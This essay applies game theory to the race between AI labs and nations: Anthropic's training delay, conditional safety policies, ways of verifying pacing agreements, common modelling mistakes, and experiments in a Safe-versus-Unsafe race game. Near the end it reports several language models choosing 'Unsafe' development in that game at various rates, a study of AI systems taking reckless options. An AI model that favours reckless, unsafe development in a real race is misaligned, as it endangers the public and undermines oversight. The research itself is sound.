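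These steps are not strategic commitments, since Anthropic can reverse them and, as Parekh notes, Amodei calls them experiments. They may still be costly signals, because six weeks is a long time if, as Amodei argues, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs, but an insincere company would also be happy to take a step that investors like.

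The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. A short wait might come from a company that would slow down further if its rivals did, or from one that wants credit for a delay it would barely notice.

Rivals would struggle to check any of this. They cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November, or whether its researchers put a new model to work on the tenth day. The embedded evaluators might be able to, provided they can report what they find. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This may prevent misuse, but it keeps capabilities hidden for longer, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic could offset this by telling its rivals how capable its unreleased models are.

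Amodei also expects good practices to spread through hiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this works, restraint benefits a lab even without the threat of retaliation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may name a practice just to show that they fit in. A bigger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which speeds up the race, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

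The labs' written safety policies have become more conditional. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must announce the adjustment. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models outpaced its safety measures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone, though Anthropic did delay its training alone nine months later.

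A lab can in good faith promise to keep its safeguards only as long as its rivals keep theirs. Tit-for-tat is conditional too, and an unconditional promise to be careful gives rivals no reason to be careful themselves. But conditional promises depend on each lab judging the others correctly. If one lab wrongly concludes that another has dropped its safeguards and relaxes its own, the other may follow, just as two tit-for-tat players can fall into retaliation after a single misread move.

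### Between governments

A law could supply the penalties that the labs' promises lack. Amodei wants the United States to require testing, outside evaluators and a waiting period like Anthropic's. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wants it to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For American companies, the government would then act as the third party who holds the deposits in the first section, but nobody can do this between the United States and China.

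The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side could use it to check that the other had slowed down. After his summit with Xi, Trump rejected joint safety work with China.

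Official Chinese warnings about AI have grown stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is some evidence that people in the Party see the danger, which matters for whether the race is a stag hunt, but it doesn't commit China to anything. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks among the compact's aims.

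Independent checks would be the hard part. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries that would both prefer restraint need verification, because they cannot punish a breach they haven't detected. A big undeclared data centre is one of the easier breaches to detect. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors have a fair chance of finding the site.

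It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Labs use the same chips to serve customers, make models safer and make them more capable, and a pacing agreement would restrict only the last. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training run. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

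Counting chips would also miss better training methods, which let a lab make more progress with the same hardware. A complete halt to large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a slower pace, and checking a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait would require inspectors inside the lab. American labs might accept inspectors from an American evaluator, but it would be harder for two rival governments to accept them from each other.

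### Cheap talk or first steps?

A sceptic can explain everything the labs did in 2026 without assuming that any of them wants to slow down. A lab gives up nothing by praising a rival's essay or signing an accord that sets no limit on speed. Even Anthropic's delay serves its own interests, because it is partly meant to protect the company's models from theft, which would help competitors catch up. On this view, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and will restrain themselves only to the extent that they lose nothing by it.

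On a more hopeful reading, cooperation between players who don't trust each other would have to start like this. In a stag hunt, a lab that doubts its rivals should not slow down much before they do. It can take a small step that would do it little harm if rivals didn't reciprocate, make its conduct easier to check, and see whether anyone follows. Anthropic went from an essay to outside evaluators to a delayed training run in eleven weeks, which is roughly what a lab trying to build trust would do.

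Anthropic's delay is harder to dismiss as cheap talk than anything before it, but it is one company's decision and the company can reverse it. Its rivals' reaction will be more informative. If OpenAI or Google delayed a training run and let outsiders confirm it, that would be good evidence that the labs reciprocate restraint. If its rivals use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have less reason to wait next time.

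## How these models mislead, and how to check them

Game theory can explain why OpenAI or Google might reciprocate Anthropic's delay, but it cannot predict whether they will. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doesn't think prediction is its purpose. In *Economic Fables* (2012), he compares economic models to fables, which leave out most of life to make one point clear. A good fable can change how someone sees a situation, but it would be foolish to rely on one for forecasts or instructions.

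A sceptic can point to five common mistakes in arguments about AI races, and people who want to slow down make them as readily as people who want to race.

### Naming the game too early

Writers can easily name a game before ranking its payoffs. Axios called the AI race a "classic" prisoner's dilemma because of competitive pressure and the fear of China, but both could be just as strong in a stag hunt.

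Many researchers modelled the Cold War arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower would most like to arm while the other disarmed. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) tested this with a survey of the US Senate, a survey of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both countries' political declarations. The results suggested a "perceptual dilemma" instead, in which both sides like mutual disarmament best, but each thinks the other would rather arm while its rival disarms. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) returned to this idea.

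The payoffs from the first section show how this could trap them. Suppose each superpower really has the stag hunt payoffs, with a temptation of 2, but believes the other's temptation is 5. Each expects the other to arm whatever happens, so each arms too, and both get 1 instead of 3. Each then sees the other arming and concludes that its belief was right.

The survey evidence is open to doubt. Politicians have good reason to say they prefer mutual disarmament even if they don't, and the Soviet answers came from stand-ins. But the difference between the two dilemmas matters in practice. A follow-up also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports an experiment in which players faced an opponent that either kept to the status quo or took steps to disarm. The steps to disarm drew significantly more cooperation from players in a perceptual dilemma than from those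 in a prisoner's dilemma. If American and Chinese leaders misjudge each other in the same way, small unilateral steps could do more good than they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

Many situations fit more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 multi-actor AI risks to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three of them on average. They turned these matches into 1,535 scenarios and tested 15 language models on them. Across these tests, the models failed 39 percent of the time to choose the action that was best for the players as a whole.

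"Arms race" is an even looser label. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) lists supposed races in space, AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the military rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", noting that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. Companies could still be racing to build AGI, but that would be a separate game with different players.

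### Choosing payoffs to fit the answer

Human extinction has no established payoff, so whoever builds the model has to choose a number, and a modest change to it can reverse the result. Papenhausen, for example, assumed that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, which put the threshold for restraint at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With a ratio of five, the threshold would be 17 percent, and someone who put the danger at 10 percent would have no reason to hold back. The algebra can't establish which ratio is correct, though Papenhausen may well be right that nine is too low.

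People can also choose payoffs after the fact to fit a lab's behaviour. A payoff includes everything a player cares about, so they can always find payoffs that explain what the lab did. If Anthropic delays a training run, they can say it valued safety or the goodwill of investors, and if it goes ahead, they can say it valued its lead. Because this kind of explanation fits either choice, it doesn't help predict the next one.

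The remedy is to set the payoffs before working out the answer, and then report how much each number can change before the answer does. The RAND formula makes this easy, because anyone who disagrees with its numbers can substitute their own.

### "If we don't, they will"

This argument treats one equilibrium as a forecast, and in a stag hunt that forecast can be self-fulfilling. If a government insists that its rival is bound to race, and races for that reason, it gives the rival a reason to race too. Labs can also produce a race that none of them wanted, even though each can truthfully say, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that stopping alone wouldn't help.

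The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable in 1939, but the German army gave up on a bomb in 1942, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else kept working. After Hiroshima, Stalin greatly accelerated what had been a small Soviet programme. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats nuclear weapons and the space race as the clearest cases of American projects provoking a response from rivals, and warns that an American bid for decisive superiority in AI could provoke one too.

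In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom criticised a similar mistake in environmental policy, the use of the prisoner's dilemma as a metaphor. Economists had assumed that people sharing a fishery or a pasture would ruin it unless the state took over or someone privatised it. But fishers and herders, unlike the jailed prisoners in the story, can often change the rules.

One of her cases is the Turkish port of Alanya, where about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they listed every fishing spot and began drawing lots for them each September. Each fisher then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that. They needed few inspectors, because anyone who had a good spot for the day would turn up to use it and find whoever had taken it out of turn.

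AI labs can also change some of their rules, for example by letting in outside evaluators. However, Ostrom's successful groups were mostly small and stable, and could usually survive a few breaches while they learned. There are few enough labs, but they can't see each other's training runs as easily as fishers can see each other's boats, and one breach could end the game before they learn from it.

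### How people and language models play

An equilibrium can be a poor forecast even when the payoffs are known exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each won 50.

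A company that won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Two companies that always played Safe could expect 59 points each. Two that always played Unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent.

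*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts 98 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent when it is 90. But real players' choices didn't differ significantly between the two risk levels. Their attitudes to risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

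Among players who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just played Unsafe. This resembles tit-for-tat, and it suggests that one lab's recklessness could spread to others.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Among players who had just played Safe against a rival who did the same, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, players further ahead were estimated to be more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance and caution that the results show associations and don't prove cause.

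The game also differs from the AI race in important ways. A setback hurt only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt its rivals and everyone else. Players couldn't negotiate or let in inspectors. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, then ran language models in the same game. Humans had played Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Even a model close to the human average could play differently from people. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, but Claude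 Opus 5 used only two.

A language model may also play without understanding the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. It played Unsafe between 0 and about 33 percent of the time, depending on the story that came with the rules. Stronger models would probably do better on this test, but the results are still a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for lab executives. We can infer little about real labs from them unless those labs start handing strategic decisions to their models.

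### More than two minds

A game matrix that treats OpenAI as a single player can't represent conflicts within the company, such as the one in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Investors have their own payoffs. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries about AI are probably genuine but thinks commercial ambition comes first, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares to the public. Anthropic was then promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, and people who buy shares on that basis may not welcome a long pause. A country's leader may also value winning far more than its citizens would, because superintelligence could give whoever controls it enormous power at home.

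The race also has more than two sides. Open-weight developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and an agreement among the leading labs wouldn't bind those developers. Extra players also make trust harder. Suppose a lab needs to be 53 percent confident that everyone else will hold back, the figure from the RAND example with a cost of 3. That is enough confidence to have in a single rival, but with five rivals who decide independently, the lab needs 88 percent confidence in each.

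That calculation is too pessimistic if some of the five developers are far behind. A developer two years behind the frontier can keep working through a six-month pause without overtaking anyone. Disagreement inside a lab can also help, because employees who want a slowdown are more likely to report a breach.

### Who pays for cooperation?

When Coca-Cola and Pepsi cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Karpf suspects something similar of pacing, and calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Rivals would have to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and a slower race could preserve Anthropic's lead.

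Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay may end up applying for jobs there. If their pay matches the staff's, it will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, and would rather see regulators hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

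Supporters of pacing have a good reply to part of this. A limit on the most capable models restrains the leaders first, and smaller companies can keep catching up until they reach it too. Pacing could therefore shrink Anthropic's lead. A policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good for the public. Pacing is meant to protect outsiders from a catastrophe, whereas a price cartel gives its customers nothing in return for higher prices. But pacing would also make outsiders wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

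The reply is weaker for rules that cost every company the same amount, such as compulsory audits, because small companies can afford them less easily. Applying these rules only above a high capability threshold would help. Karpf's complaint about self-regulation has also weakened somewhat since Amodei called for binding laws in November, but it still applies to the voluntary White House Accord.

### What a written model is good for

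Defenders of game theory can accept most of these criticisms and ask what the alternative is. Someone who says "whoever slows alone loses" is also using a model, just without writing it down. Writing it down, as Abraham and colleagues did, shows what the claim depends on. Ash and Papenhausen disagree about whether to race, but the algebra narrows much of their dispute to one ratio that they can argue about.

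Ostrom criticised the prisoner's dilemma as a guide to policy because she objected to treating the rules of one game as facts about the world. She still built models herself, including a game in which herders negotiate their own contract and pay someone to enforce it.

But a formula shows only the assumptions its author thought to include. Readers of the RAND model can dispute the size of c because they can see it, but they may not notice that the model leaves out employees, open-weight developers and every other country.

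### Checking "if we pause, China wins"

Five questions catch most of these mistakes. They work well on this sentence, which people often use to end an argument about slowing down.

1. Who is playing? "We" might be one lab, all American labs or the US government. If one lab pauses, the most likely winner is another American lab.
2. What can each player do, and what can it see? A pause could last two weeks or ten years, and it could depend on China pausing too. If American labs are six months ahead, a two-month pause costs them part of their lead but not all of it.
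3. How does each player rank the outcomes? China "wins" only if it can control what it builds. It also matters whether China's leaders would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, and the evidence on that is thin.
4. Does play repeat? If the United States could detect Chinese cheating and restart in time, it could try a pause without staking everything on it. If AGI might arrive before anyone noticed, it couldn't.
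5. Who else does it affect? *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A war that started that way would not spare countries that had stayed out of the race.

A testable version of the sentence would be that if American labs stop for longer than their lead, China carries on, and Washington notices too late to restart, a Chinese lab will win the race. This is a serious objection to a long, unconditional pause, but a much weaker one to a short pause or a treaty that both sides can check.
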